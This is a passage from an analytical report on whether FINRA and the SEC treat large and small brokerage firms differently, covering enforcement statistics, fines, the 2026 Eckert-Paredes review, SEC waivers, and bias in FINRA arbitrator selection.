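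Enforcement has nonetheless declined a lot over the longer run. Financial Planning counts a record 1,147 settlements and complaints in 2015, more than twice any of Eversheds Sutherland's totals since 2020. Brian Rubin, one of the lawyers who compiled those totals, told InvestmentNews that one of two reasons for the latest drop was that there are fewer brokerages and representatives. That cannot explain much, because the number of firms fell by only 2% in 2025 and, by FINRA's count, the number of representatives rose slightly.

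Rubin's other reason is that FINRA has been working with firms to resolve issues instead of sending them to enforcement. This is more plausible and more relevant to firm size. FINRA now has a Rapid Remediation program, which alerts a firm to certain potential problems so that it can fix them without an enforcement case. It also sends firms "report cards" drawn from its market surveillance, according to FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026). Firms with full-time compliance staff can probably act on such warnings faster. If so, the program would keep more large-firm cases than small-firm ones out of the public record. FINRA could settle this by publishing how many alerts it sends to firms of each size and how many end without a case.

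The decline may have continued into 2026. FINRA also enforces the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board's rules, which cover dealers in state and local government bonds, and it settled fewer cases under those rules in the first part of the year (O'Donnell, 2026, *FINRA settled actions for MSRB rule violations in 2026 so far down*). Benjamin Edwards, a law professor at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told O'Donnell that it was hard to know whether the drop was a statistical blip or a sign that FINRA had become more lenient.

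### What the fines add

Fines are a second measure of FINRA's strictness, but a few cases account for much of the total. Eversheds Sutherland counted $75 million in fines for 2025, up 27% from $59 million in 2024. One $26 million fine was more than a third of the 2025 total. Without it, the total would have been about $50 million, 15% less than the year before. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports that this fine was against two affiliated companies, Robinhood Financial and Robinhood Securities.

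A single large case can also distort the average fine. The average per action rose 63%, from $107,000 in 2024 to $174,000 in 2025, but without the Robinhood case the 2025 average is about $115,000. In 2023, a $24 million fine against Bank of America's securities arm made up about 27% of the year's fines, according to ThinkAdvisor's figures. The fine was for spoofing, or placing fake orders to move a price, in the market for US government bonds. Because of such cases, FINRA could appear to have become more lenient towards large firms from 2023 to 2024 and tougher from 2024 to 2025.

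Total monetary sanctions, which include fines, restitution and disgorgement, rose by 77% to $154 million in 2025. The Robinhood fine was only $26 million of the roughly $67 million increase, although Chief Investment Officer attributes the increase largely to the Robinhood penalty. Total fines rose by $16 million, so about $51 million of the increase must have come from restitution and disgorgement. These are weaker evidence of strictness than fines, because a firm that only has to return what it took is no worse off than if it had never taken it.

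Large firms probably pay a large share of FINRA's fines. Ten of the 431 actions in 2025 brought fines of $1 million or more. One was $26 million, so the ten totaled at least $35 million, almost half of the year's fines. If most of the ten were against large firms, as seems likely, large firms pay far more per case than small ones.

It is still unclear whether large firms pay more relative to their size. Members' combined revenue runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so $75 million in fines is less than 0.04% of it. FINRA charts revenue by size class, but its yearly enforcement statistics don't divide fines the same way. If large firms earned 80% of the revenue, for example, they would have to pay $60 million of the $75 million for fines to take an equal share of revenue from each class. They might well pay that much in a year with a case like Robinhood's and less in a year without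 one. Even then, equal shares would be a sign of fairness only if the classes also did equal harm per dollar earned.

The 2022 revision of the Sanction Guidelines set higher ranges for larger firms, which should by now have raised their fines. InsuranceNewsNet's *Analysis of FINRA disciplinary actions shows decrease in sanctions and cases* notes that the revision also separated the ranges for individuals from those for firms. Both enforcement staff and adjudicators use the guidelines.

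The totals give little sign of a jump. By FINRA's figures, fines and disgorgement together averaged $74 million a year from 2020 to 2022 and $89 million a year in 2023 and 2024. The Bank of America fine alone accounts for $12 million of that $15 million difference. There were 14 fines of $1 million or more in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. This is a crude test, because the totals mix firms with individuals and a case that FINRA settled in 2023 may have begun years earlier. The figures could therefore mask an effect of the new ranges, but they show no run of huge fines following the removal of the ceiling.

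One reason may be that most cases never reach a hearing. Paul Eckert, a law professor at William & Mary, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, reviewed FINRA's enforcement program at FINRA's invitation. They report that the overwhelming majority of cases against firms end in a negotiated settlement (Eckert and Paredes, 2026). They recommended that FINRA make clear that the guidelines also apply to settlements, and FINRA has since added this to its internal procedures. The need for this change suggests that staff may not always have treated the ranges as binding when they negotiated settlements.

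Staff who don't start from the guidelines usually start from earlier settlements. If a large firm bargained its fine down to $200,000 in 2021, the next large firm's lawyers will cite that case, and a reduction won through good representation becomes standard. Eckert and Paredes worry instead about fines that are too high. They recommend that past settlements not be the main justification for exceeding the published range. This protects small firms more than large ones, because for some violations the range for large firms has no upper limit.

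### Individuals and firms

FINRA excludes many people from the industry each year but hardly any firms, which raises the suspicion that individuals take the blame for their employers. The table shows FINRA's total sanctions for 2020 to 2024 divided by the average number of registered firms and representatives.

| 2020 to 2024 | Firms | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Expelled or barred | 19 | 1,102 |
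| Suspended | 16 | 1,700 |
| Average number registered | 3,351 | 622,712 |
| Expelled or barred per 10,000 a year | 11 | 3.5 |
| Suspended per 10,000 a year | 10 | 5.5 |

A firm was about three times as likely to be expelled in a given year as a representative was to be barred. FINRA barred far more representatives than it expelled firms, but only because there are about 186 times as many representatives. The rates are approximate, partly because some of the people FINRA barred may already have left the industry.

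A better test would start with the brokers FINRA has barred and count how often it also charged the firm that was supposed to supervise them. If a broker at a firm of 5,000 steals from customers, the firm can argue that he evaded a good compliance system, and FINRA may agree, sometimes correctly. That argument is harder to make at a firm of eight, where the supervisor probably worked in the same room. If, for example, FINRA charged the employer in 40% of the cases at small firms and 10% of those at large ones, the gap would be worth investigating, though researchers would still need to compare the quality of supervision. FINRA's totals don't identify employers, but its published decisions and the employment histories on BrokerCheck should make the test possible, if slow.

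### The missing study

No published study of FINRA appears to have compared large and small firms while holding constant both the violation and the harm to customers. The law firms' tallies only count cases and add up fines. The article on investment bankers reports how often FINRA sanctioned one profession and does not compare firms by size. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis has compared large and small brokerages, but he used the SEC's cases, so his findings are about the SEC rather than FINRA.

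FINRA's recent review doesn't fill this gap either. Eckert and Paredes held dozens of meetings, including with FINRA's staff and board, member firms, trade associations, defense lawyers, state regulators and investor advocates. They say their recommendations rest on personal judgment, not on data-driven analysis, empirical testing or an audit. FINRA had not asked for an audit, and they looked at its docket only enough to understand how the process works.

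The study would not be very hard to design. A researcher could take all settlements for one type of violation, such as excessive trading, and record the customers' losses, the length of the misconduct, the firm's past record, whether it reported itself, and the fine. The researcher could then check whether large firms paid less than small ones for similar losses. It would be best to separate cases from before and after the 2022 revision of the guidelines.

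The shortage of cases is a more serious obstacle. If the 103 small-firm actions of 2025 were spread over 20 kinds of violation, there would be about five of each. Even with ten years of data, some comparisons would rest on a handful of large firms. Settlements also vary in how much detail they include. Eckert and Paredes recommend that settlements give enough context, both mitigating and aggravating, for a reader to see why the sanction was appropriate, and a fuller account of any credit for cooperation. They intend this to help firms and customers, but it would help researchers just as much.

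Without such a study, the case counts can't show whether FINRA unfairly targets small firms, responds correctly to worse conduct at small firms, or is lenient with large firms before a case becomes public. The fines do rule out one crude version of capture, in which FINRA refuses to impose costly penalties on prominent members, but they reveal little about whether $26 million was enough.

### Would the 2026 reforms favor firms with more money?

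The review may change how FINRA treats large and small firms even though none of its 24 recommendations distinguishes between them. Many would give firms more chances to contest FINRA's actions. Eckert and Paredes want firms to be able to contest the merits as soon as a case reaches the enforcement department, and want FINRA to explain any quantitative method it used to detect the violation. They also want firms to be able to read all the testimony before responding to proposed charges and to meet the department's leaders afterwards. They propose a neutral official to hear objections to burdensome demands for information.

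These protections are reasonable, and a small firm facing a mistaken charge could badly need them. But they are worth more when the potential fine is larger. Suppose using them costs $60,000 in legal fees and reduces the fine by a fifth. A firm facing a $5 million fine would cut it by $1 million, while a firm facing a $50,000 fine would cut it by only $10,000 and would do better to skip the meetings and pay. Large firms face larger fines, and many already have lawyers on staff who can review transcripts or challenge a statistical method. FINRA removed the page limit on written responses to proposed charges, so any firm can submit 200 pages, but not every firm can afford to prepare them.

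Two other proposals would help large firms because of the kinds of trouble they get into. Under one, FINRA would avoid duplicating cases that the SEC, the Justice Department or other authorities are already pursuing, unless its own case would add something. A global bank is more likely than a 12-person brokerage to have several authorities investigating the same conduct. The other concerns firms that could lose their FINRA membership by settling with a government agency. Eckert and Paredes would let such a firm submit a draft application to keep its membership before it signs the settlement, so that it knows the consequences in advance. This would make settlements easier to reach and would weaken the threat of exclusion during the negotiations, which matters most to firms with a lot of business to lose.

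Eckert and Paredes argue that FINRA's chief executive should be more involved in discussions of specific cases before they are resolved, within guardrails, including by advising on whether formal action is warranted. Of their recommendations, this one bears most directly on capture. Until recently the chief executive did not ordinarily take part in these discussions, but FINRA has already expanded the role. There is a good case for the change, since someone has to make sure staff follow the organization's priorities. But any pressure from large firms would probably reach FINRA's leaders first, and the change brings the most senior of them closer to individual cases. A public record of when the chief executive intervened, and in which firms' cases, would make the risk much easier to judge.

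Another proposal is to reconsider who approves settlements. FINRA's rules give that power to the National Adjudicatory Council, which has long delegated it to the staff of the Office of Disciplinary Affairs. If the council took it back, settlements would go before a body with a narrow non-industry majority, but industry members would also gain a say in cases that now go only to staff. Whether this would help large firms depends on which industry members sit on the council and whether they must recuse themselves from cases involving a competitor or business partner.

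Some of the recommendations would help small firms more than large ones. A public enforcement manual and a better searchable archive of past cases would give everyone information that firms now pay former FINRA lawyers for. Expanding the procedure for minor violations and raising its $2,500 ceiling would let a firm end a technical case cheaply. Credit for cooperation would no longer require "extraordinary" efforts, so a small firm that promptly repaid its customers might qualify without hiring outside counsel to investigate. Eckert and Paredes also want FINRA to acknowledge that case statistics are an imperfect measure of success. Small firms would gain the most from that if their owners are right that staff pursue them to keep the numbers up.

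The order in which FINRA makes the changes therefore matters. By the time the review came out on June 30, 2026, FINRA had introduced the two extra meetings, a 30-day period for responding to proposed charges, post-response meetings with enforcement leaders and a way to challenge information requests. It had not yet published the manual, and its list of completed changes did not include a larger program for minor violations or a better archive. So far the reforms have mostly given firms more chances to argue their case, and small firms are still waiting for several of the measures that would reduce what they need to spend to do so.

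Eckert and Paredes suggest that FINRA periodically review its cases by type of violation, including matters in which it took no formal action, and that it record and review departures from the Sanction Guidelines. Such a review could eventually supply the missing evidence on firm size, because FINRA holds the confidential files and could compare how it handled similar violations at large and small firms from the moment its staff discovered them. FINRA would only have to add firm size to the review and publish the results.

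## Does a government regulator treat large and small firms more equally?

Suppose a researcher with access to FINRA's confidential files found that large firms paid 30% less than small ones for the same violation and the same harm. To estimate how much of that gap comes from self-regulation, the researcher could compare FINRA with the SEC, which collects no membership fees from brokers and gives them no votes. If large firms also paid 25% less at the SEC, self-regulation would explain only about 5 points of FINRA's gap. The rest would probably come from something the two regulators have in common, such as facing the same defense lawyers. If the SEC had no size gap, self-regulation would be the likely explanation for all 30 points.

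This comparison still lacks evidence on FINRA. The best evidence on the SEC comes from Stavros Gadinis, who circulated drafts of his study in 2009 and published the final article in 2012.

### Three decisions in an SEC case

Gadinis collected every SEC action against broker-dealers in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007. In the first draft of his study, *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (2009), he counted a firm as big if it was listed on a stock exchange. Unlike under FINRA's size classes, a huge private partnership would count as small. He controlled for the type of violation and for the harm to investors, which he estimated from disgorgement.

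The SEC first decides whom to charge. Gadinis, in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, his summary of the published article, reports that 40% of actions against big firms named only the company, compared with 10% for smaller firms. At least one individual therefore faced charges in 60% of big-firm cases and 90% of the others. These appear to be raw percentages, without the controls he used for the other two decisions. (For auditors, Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC was less likely to name the largest audit firms, even after controlling for severity.)

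The SEC then decides whether to sue in court or hold an administrative proceeding before a judge who works inside the agency. Court is worse for a broker, because a court injunction is more likely to end in a ban from the industry. For the same violation and comparable harm, big firms and their employees were more likely to avoid court.

The last decision is which sanction to impose. In administrative cases involving the same violation and comparable harm, big firms and their employees were less likely to be banned than small firms and their employees.

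The sizes of the last two gaps come only from the draft, as a law firm summarized it in *Outcome of SEC Actions Appear to Favor Larger Broker-Dealers than Smaller Ones*. The final article may have revised them.

| | Big firms | Smaller firms | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions naming only the company | 40% | 10% | Published, 2012 |
| Employees who had to go to court | 44% | 73% | Draft, 2009 |
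| Defendants in administrative cases who received a permanent bar | 5% | 25% | Draft, 2009 |

The law firm also says a big firm is 75% less likely to go to court than a small firm in a similar case. This figure may refer to odds, which statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes, since it seems too large for the gap between 44% and 73%. Odds of 44 to 56 are 71% lower than odds of 73 to 27.

SEC fines were about the same for large and small firms, but small-firm defendants were five times as likely as large-firm defendants to be permanently excluded from the industry.

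### Were the cases really alike?

One objection is that the SEC may have had weaker evidence against big firms. Many SEC cases end in settlements, which depend on what each side expects to happen at trial. If the SEC thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a five-year suspension against a small firm's broker and a 50% chance against a big firm's, it might reasonably settle for four years in the first case and two and a half in the second. Gadinis could control for the violation and the harm, but not for the strength of the evidence.

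Weak evidence doesn't fit easily with the equal fines, though, because it should have lowered those too, unless big firms were paying more than their cases warranted in exchange for sparing their people. That trade would suit both sides, since the firm would pay with shareholders' money, its executives would keep their careers, and the SEC would have a respectable fine to announce.

Disgorgement is also an imperfect measure of harm. Some frauds cost investors a lot but earn the wrongdoer very little. The two sides may also bargain over disgorgement. If a big firm's lawyers get it reduced, the case will look less harmful than it was and a light sanction will seem more appropriate, which would hide part of the gap between large and small firms.

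Selection at the earlier stages probably hides some of the difference in treatment too. If the SEC charges fewer employees of big firms and lets off the least culpable, the rest should be worse offenders on average, and under equal treatment they should receive more bars than small-firm employees. Some of the cases that the SEC kept out of court because the firm was big would also be serious ones that it would have taken to federal court against a small firm, so the administrative cases against big firms should have produced harsher sanctions.

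The sample is a bigger weakness. The SEC counted 94 broker-dealer actions in fiscal 2005, 75 in 2006 and 89 in 2007, so Gadinis probably had a few hundred cases at most, divided among many kinds of violation. According to the law firm's summary, he chose the years to avoid the dot-com crash and the financial crisis. That choice makes the cases more typical of their time but leaves out the period when the SEC was under the most pressure to punish large banks.

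At least one of the three results is dated. Choi and Pritchard (2017) describe the SEC's shift toward administrative proceedings, which by fiscal 2022 made up 88% of its actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, according to the NYU Pollack Center for Law & Business's *SEC Enforcement Activity FY2022 Update*. That left the SEC little room to favor some firms in its choice of venue. This may have changed since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that defendants facing SEC fines for fraud have a right to a jury trial, which administrative proceedings don't provide.

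The practice of charging only the company seems to have lasted longer. Choi (2020), in *The Impact of SEC Enforcement Decisions*, cites Citigroup's $285 million settlement in 2011, in which the SEC charged no top officers. The campaign group Better Markets (2024) reviewed cases that the SEC had highlighted in its 2023 enforcement report and complained that in most of them the SEC had not charged the individuals responsible. But the review did not compare large firms with small ones, so it cannot show whether the gap between them survived.

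### Better controls and deeper pockets

There are reasonable arguments for treating large firms differently. They tend to have better compliance systems, so a violation is more likely to be the work of a few people who got around the rules, and less likely to happen again. They can also afford to compensate victims. A small firm that has spent its customers' money may have nothing left to pay them, and the SEC can then do little except remove the people who ran it.

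There is some evidence that large firms do behave better. SLCG Economic Consulting's *Smaller Brokerage Firms Are Even Worse!* reports higher misconduct rates at firms with 400 to 999 brokers than at larger firms, and still higher rates at smaller firms. That could explain why small firms face more cases, but not why they get heavier sanctions in matched cases.

Gadinis checked whether the violations were the same by reading cases about failure to supervise subordinates, where better controls should make the most difference. The facts and specific omissions were so similar that he considered big-firm and small-firm cases virtually indistinguishable from a law enforcement point of view. Another reader of the files might disagree, but his comparison addresses the objection where it is strongest.

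The defense is stronger for companies than for their employees. Barring a company can hurt thousands of colleagues and customers who did nothing wrong, while barring one dishonest broker protects his future customers and doesn't harm his past victims. He also deserves no credit for a compliance system that he evaded. If anything, getting around a good system suggests more determination than cheating where nobody was checking. His employer can dismiss him, but only a regulator can stop him from joining another brokerage or starting his own.

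The SEC may have treated these defendants differently because of their roles rather than the size of their firms. A defendant from a small firm is more likely to be its owner, who designed the scheme and kept the proceeds, whereas one from a big firm may be a middle manager who missed a warning. Controls for violation and harm would not fully capture that difference. The supervision cases suggest that role doesn't explain the whole gap, but a newer study could test this by recording each defendant's job.

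Gadinis also found that big firms headquartered in desirable locations received lower sanctions than big firms elsewhere, which he took as tentative evidence that officials favored possible future employers. The gap between big and small firms persisted in cases where both were likely to have hired outside lawyers, so better representation does not obviously explain it. Gadinis's *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (2009), a later draft, added the possibility that the SEC's limited resources weaken its bargaining position against big firms. Any of these causes could operate without industry funding.

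### Who gets a waiver

The SEC can also be lenient after settling a case, by waiving restrictions on raising money that certain serious violations trigger automatically. One restriction stops a firm from using a common exemption to sell securities privately with less disclosure. Another stops a large, well-known company from selling securities to the public without advance SEC review. The firm must show good cause to get either waiver, and SEC staff guidelines make this harder when there is a criminal conviction or an intentional violation.

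Large financial firms received almost 82% of these waivers between July 2003 and December 2014, although they were fewer than 4% of defendants in SEC cases, according to Velikonja's 2019 testimony to Congress (*Written Testimony of Urska Velikonja*). She defined large financial firms as brokers or investment advisers that had more than 1,000 employees and belonged to a public company.

In a reply to Velikonja's research, Knight reasonably objected that the 82% figure is meaningless without knowing how many waivers each group requested. If large firms made 82% of the requests and the SEC approved half of each group's requests, large firms would receive 82% of the waivers without any favoritism. Most defendants also have little use for a waiver, since someone who ran a Ponzi scheme from home, for example, is unlikely to need quick access to the bond market.

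Velikonja found that financial firms owned by public companies almost always got a waiver when they were disqualified, so their large share of waivers does not come only from asking more often. Waivers were much rarer overall. Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms*, an analysis done with Velikonja, found 762 settlements from fiscal 2008 to 2017 that triggered a disqualification, and the SEC granted waivers in 197 (26%). Neither finding controls for the seriousness of the violations, which Gadinis tried to do, so the SEC's defenders could say that the 565 cases without waivers included more deliberate fraud.

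Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said in 2015 that the SEC would deny a waiver where the misconduct warranted it, whatever the institution's size (LexBlog, *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers*, 2015). She also said that the SEC had approved only about half of the requests for two types of waiver over the previous year and a half. Her figure covers a much shorter period than Velikonja's data, so both could be accurate.

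JPMorgan's record is harder to defend. Roll Call counted seven SEC settlements over ten years that should have triggered disqualification, and the SEC granted waivers every time. After two or three such cases, the argument that the bank's controls make a repeat unlikely becomes less convincing. Knight replies that a firm's past violations count only if they suggest it might commit the kind of fraud that the disqualification exists to prevent. That is a fair reading of the law, but one of the seven settlements involved bid-rigging in the municipal bond market, which gives some reason to worry about such fraud.

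The other common argument for waivers is that disqualifying a big bank would harm innocent people. Velikonja thinks banks exaggerate this harm. In 2009, Bank of America insisted that it could not operate without a waiver and refused to settle unless it got one. The SEC granted it. In 2014, the SEC denied the bank the same waiver, and by her account the bank was not harmed. Citigroup also did fine without one.

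But if losing the privilege does a bank so little harm, a waiver isn't much of a favor. *Reforming the SEC’s Waiver Process to Support Efficient and Fair Markets* (2025), by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, argues instead that disqualifications are often more significant to firms than the sanction itself. If that's right, waivers are valuable, and it matters a lot that large firms get most of them. A waiver's value probably depends on the privilege. In 2014, Bank of America was refused a waiver only for automatic registration, and losing that means some paperwork and perhaps a few days' delay. Losing the private-sale exemption could force a bank out of a line of business.

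The bargaining in 2009 is the part of this dispute most relevant to self-regulators, because a large firm could hold up a settlement until a government agency gave it what it wanted, even with no fees or board seats involved. In 2019 the SEC made such bargaining easier by agreeing to consider a settlement offer and a waiver request together, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Chairman Announces Significant Changes to Commission Procedures* (2019). Velikonja supported a draft bill that would have separated the two and required a public hearing and a commissioners' vote on each waiver. In October 2025, SIFMA (2025) asked the SEC for a new regulation to govern the process, which it considers opaque. Velikonja also considers it opaque.

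### The same rules under a different regulator

Regulators are usually hard to compare because each one polices different firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, happened to avoid this problem for investment advisers, who manage or recommend investments for clients. In 2012 it moved most advisers with $25 million to $100 million in assets from the SEC to state regulators without changing the rules they had to follow.

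Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that left SEC oversight with 4,683 firms that stayed under it and had less than $1 billion in assets. They tracked customer complaints against the firms' 89,752 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014. They then subtracted the change in complaints at firms that stayed from the change at firms that left, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

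On average, 1.07% of advisers received a complaint in a given year. The move raised that share by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, or 30% to 40%, relative to advisers who stayed with the SEC. An earlier draft, *Investment Adviser Regulatory Jurisdiction and Reported Misconduct* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2017), had put the increase at 60%. The gap opened while complaints in the sample as a whole were falling after the crisis.

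More complaints do not necessarily mean more misconduct. *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"* (Reuter, 2018) pointed out that the choice of regulator could also change how much misconduct gets detected and how many innocent advisers come under suspicion. If complaints rose only because state regulators were better at encouraging victims to come forward, the increase should have been largest where those regulators were strongest. Charoenwong and colleagues found instead that complaints rose less in states with more regulatory staff per firm, and hardly at all in the quarter of states whose regulators' budgets had grown the most.

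Complaints barely changed for advisers within 50 miles of the state regulator but rose by about 0.66 percentage points for those farther away. The increase was also concentrated at firms whose clients were mostly not wealthy enough to count as accredited investors, and it was larger where advisers faced less competition. This fits the earlier point that leniency benefits a firm only if its customers don't notice or have no better alternative.

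State regulators seemed less likely than the SEC to act against an adviser after a complaint, but this evidence is weaker because the estimate is imprecise. The comparison group is also imperfect. Losing 2,000 firms may have given the SEC more time for the rest, so some of the gap could come from better supervision by the SEC rather than worse supervision by the states.

None of this tests industry funding, since every regulator involved was a government body. The regulators differed in how many staff they had and how far those staff had to travel. The states collected more registration fees after the move, but the regulators could not keep them, and most governors did not raise the regulators' budgets to match the extra work. A self-regulator like FINRA keeps its fees and, with the SEC's approval, can raise them. If resources matter as much as the study suggests, that is an advantage of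 industry funding, but it has to be weighed against any influence the paying firms gain.

The reform also created a gap in supervision between large and small firms that had nothing to do with favoritism. Congress left the largest advisers with the SEC and assigned smaller ones to regulators who, on this evidence, watched them less closely. This seems to have harmed the smaller firms' clients.

### Comparing the SEC with FINRA

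Direct comparisons of the two regulators are scarce. InvestmentNews reported in 2009 on 86 charges that firms and individuals had fought before the SEC or FINRA in the year to September 2008. Defendants got 16% of all the charges dismissed, and 19% of those at the SEC. With so few charges, one or two cases could account for the difference, and the figures don't separate large firms from small ones.

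Large-firm cases appear to have fallen by similar amounts recently at the SEC and FINRA. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025) counted 56 SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025, down 30% from the year before, which is close to the drop in CSG Law's count of FINRA's large-firm cases. The SEC figure covers companies in every industry, and Cornerstone Research notes that SEC cases usually fall when the agency's leadership changes. Even so, the similar drop at a government agency makes it harder to blame FINRA's decline on industry control.

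Gadinis's results suggest that the SEC was more lenient toward large firms than small ones when imposing bars before 2008. Critics of self-regulation therefore couldn't blame FINRA's funding just because they found a gap there too. They would need to show that FINRA's gap was larger than the SEC's over similar years. The results don't rule out an effect of funding either, because they don't show whether FINRA has a gap or how large it is. Industry funding could add to whatever made the SEC lenient.

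The clearest comparison would use cases in which both regulators punished the same firms for the same conduct, since the lawyers and much of the evidence would also be the same. A researcher could check whether FINRA's sanctions fell further below the SEC's for large firms than for small ones. If FINRA follows Eckert and Paredes's advice on avoiding duplication, it would save time, but there would be fewer of these cases, which are some of the best evidence on whether self-regulation makes a difference.

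## Do investors fare worse in arbitration against large brokerages?

FINRA also runs the forum where most American investors have to bring claims against their brokers. The claims go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Outside arbitrators, rather than FINRA's staff, decide how much the firm owes the customer. They don't decide whether the firm deserves punishment, which is a matter for discipline. The customer and the brokerage both help choose the arbitrators, so a large brokerage could gain an advantage by choosing better, without any influence over FINRA.

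### From complaint to hearing

Customers arbitrate because their brokerage contracts require it. The Supreme Court upheld arbitration clauses in the late 1980s, and they have been standard ever since (Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, 2014, *The Influence of Arbitrator Background and Representation on Arbitration Outcomes*). FINRA's forum now handles the vast majority of claims among brokerages, their customers and their employees (Turk, 2025, *FINRA Arbitration as Financial Regulation*). Investors have almost no alternative to this forum, and researchers have no group of similar court claims to compare with arbitrated ones.

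A customer starts a case by filing a statement of claim, which describes the dispute and the compensation sought. The customer pays a filing fee, and the brokerage pays separate charges. Claims under $50,000 are usually heard by one arbitrator, and those over $100,000 by three. FINRA has a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators, who need some college education and five years of work experience but no law degree. Arbitrators classified as public are supposed to be independent of the securities industry, while non-public arbitrators work in it or used to. The standard panel has two public arbitrators and one non-public arbitrator.

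For each seat, a computer draws a random list of names, typically ten. Each side can strike some of the names for any reason and then ranks the rest. FINRA adds the two rankings and appoints the arbitrator with the best combined rank. Arbitrators earn $300 per hearing session, or roughly $1,200 to $2,900 for a typical case, and nothing for being on the roster.

Arbitrators don't have to explain an award unless all the parties ask them to, and courts can overturn one only on narrow grounds. Past awards are therefore one of the best guides to how an arbitrator will decide the next case. A customer may go through arbitration only once, but a large brokerage does so many times, which makes it a "repeat player" that can learn from the forum or influence it.

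### Ten names and four strikes

Suppose a list contains ten arbitrators. On a typical claim, the least generous awards 30% of what the customer asks for, the next 35%, and so on up to 75%. Each side may strike four names. For simplicity, suppose also that FINRA picks at random from the remaining names, and that a party who knows nothing about past awards strikes at random.

| Who knows the past awards | Arbitrators who might get the case | Expected award |
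|---|---|---|
| Neither side | All ten | 52.5% |
| Both sides | 50% and 55% | 52.5% |
| Only the brokerage | 30% to 55% | 42.5% |
| Only the customer | 50% to 75% | 62.5% |

When both sides know the arbitrators' past awards, each strikes the other's favorites and a moderate arbitrator gets the case. When only the brokerage knows them, it strikes the four most generous arbitrators, and the customer's random strikes don't offset this. On a $240,000 claim, the customer should then expect $102,000 instead of $126,000. The rankings would reduce the expected award further, because the brokerage would rank first the arbitrator who awards 30% of the claim.

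The advantage also depends on the number of strikes. If each side had only two, the informed brokerage could remove the 70% and 75% arbitrators, and the expected award would be 47.5%. Before 2007 strikes were unlimited, so the brokerage could have struck everyone except the 30% arbitrator.

### Do brokerages really choose better?

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, looked for this advantage in 4,699 customer disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first estimated how generous each arbitrator was by comparing awards, as a share of the amount claimed, in cases with similar allegations, financial products and brokers, at the same time and place. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more favorable to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

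The features of a case explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55%. The increase overstates the importance of arbitrators, because many had decided only a few cases, and a statistical model can fit such small groups by chance. When Egan and colleagues randomly shuffled the arbitrators among the cases, the model still explained 37%. About half of the apparent effect was therefore spurious, but the remaining 18 percentage points are still a large effect.

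For 536 cases they also had the lists of arbitrators sent to the parties, so they could compare the arbitrator who got each case with the others on its list. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides had been equally well informed, there should have been no difference.

The 50% figure comes from a fairly small part of the data, arbitrators with at least five awards who had also chaired a panel. Across all the lists, the underlying estimate was about 60% smaller and only weakly significant. However, the estimate grew as the researchers restricted the sample to arbitrators with longer records, as one would expect if the effect is real and short records are too noisy to reveal it.

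After FINRA cut the number of arbitrators a party could strike from unlimited to four per list in 2007, the tendency of industry-friendly arbitrators to get more cases fell by more than half, and awards rose by about 5 percentage points. Stronger claims after the financial crisis might explain some of the rise in awards, but the crisis would not obviously make generous arbitrators more likely to get cases.

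Choosing from the list is only part of the brokerages' advantage in this account. Arbitrators want work, and if brokerages strike the generous ones, everyone on the roster has a reason to be less generous. Egan and colleagues model an arbitrator as deciding how far to depart from what he or she thinks is fair, in order to maximize:

chance of getting the case × (fee − discomfort of departing from a fair award)

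They estimate that an arbitrator would set an award one percentage point below what seems fair in return for an extra $100. With a fee of $1,200, no arbitrator in the model would go more than 12 points below a fair award, because the discomfort of giving an unfair award would then outweigh the fee. Most of the reductions are much smaller.

In this model, customers get 53% of what they claim on average under the present system and would get 61% if FINRA assigned arbitrators at random. Of the 8 percentage points they lose, brokerages' better use of strikes accounts for 4.5 and arbitrators' competition for work accounts for 3.5. The loss is about $60,000 on the average claim of roughly $750,000, and about $19,000 on the median claim.

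A well-informed customer can avoid the first part of this loss but not the second. Her lawyer can strike the arbitrators least favorable to her, but even the others formed their habits in cases where most customers knew less. Customers would avoid the second part only if most of them became informed. Each customer who hires an expert therefore helps all the others slightly, but has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to pay for the expert.

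Seru describes the brokerages' advantage as "measurably unfair", but the benchmark is what arbitrators privately consider fair, which nobody can observe. The model estimates it from how arbitrators behave and how awards changed after 2007. If arbitrators are generally too generous or too harsh, even random assignment would give customers the wrong amount. The evidence that industry-friendly arbitrators get more cases doesn't depend on this benchmark, so it is more reliable than the $60,000 estimate.

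Choi and colleagues looked for the same competition for work in an older sample of 417 awards from 1998 to 2000. They expected people who made their living from arbitration to award less, because those people had the most to gain from pleasing brokerages. Support for the theory was mixed. Panels awarded significantly less when such a person held the second public seat, but not when that person was the chair, even though the chair has more control over the proceedings.

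### Large brokerages against small ones

The most direct evidence on brokerage size comes from Kondo's doctoral thesis, *A tale of two arbs* (2008), which studied investors' disputes at the NASD. Kondo found that pro-industry arbitrators got more cases than pro-investor ones. This tendency was strongest when investors sued large brokerages, and it was also stronger in cases that mattered more to the firm.

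Kondo then used a rule change to test whether the NASD was responsible for the bias. In November 1998 the NASD gave up most of its control over who sat on a panel and let the parties strike and rank names from a list. The bias then grew, though it should have shrunk if NASD staff had been steering cases to friendly arbitrators to help member firms. Arbitrators with relevant expertise also became less likely to get complex cases. Kondo concluded that the NASD was not the source of the bias and may have limited it.

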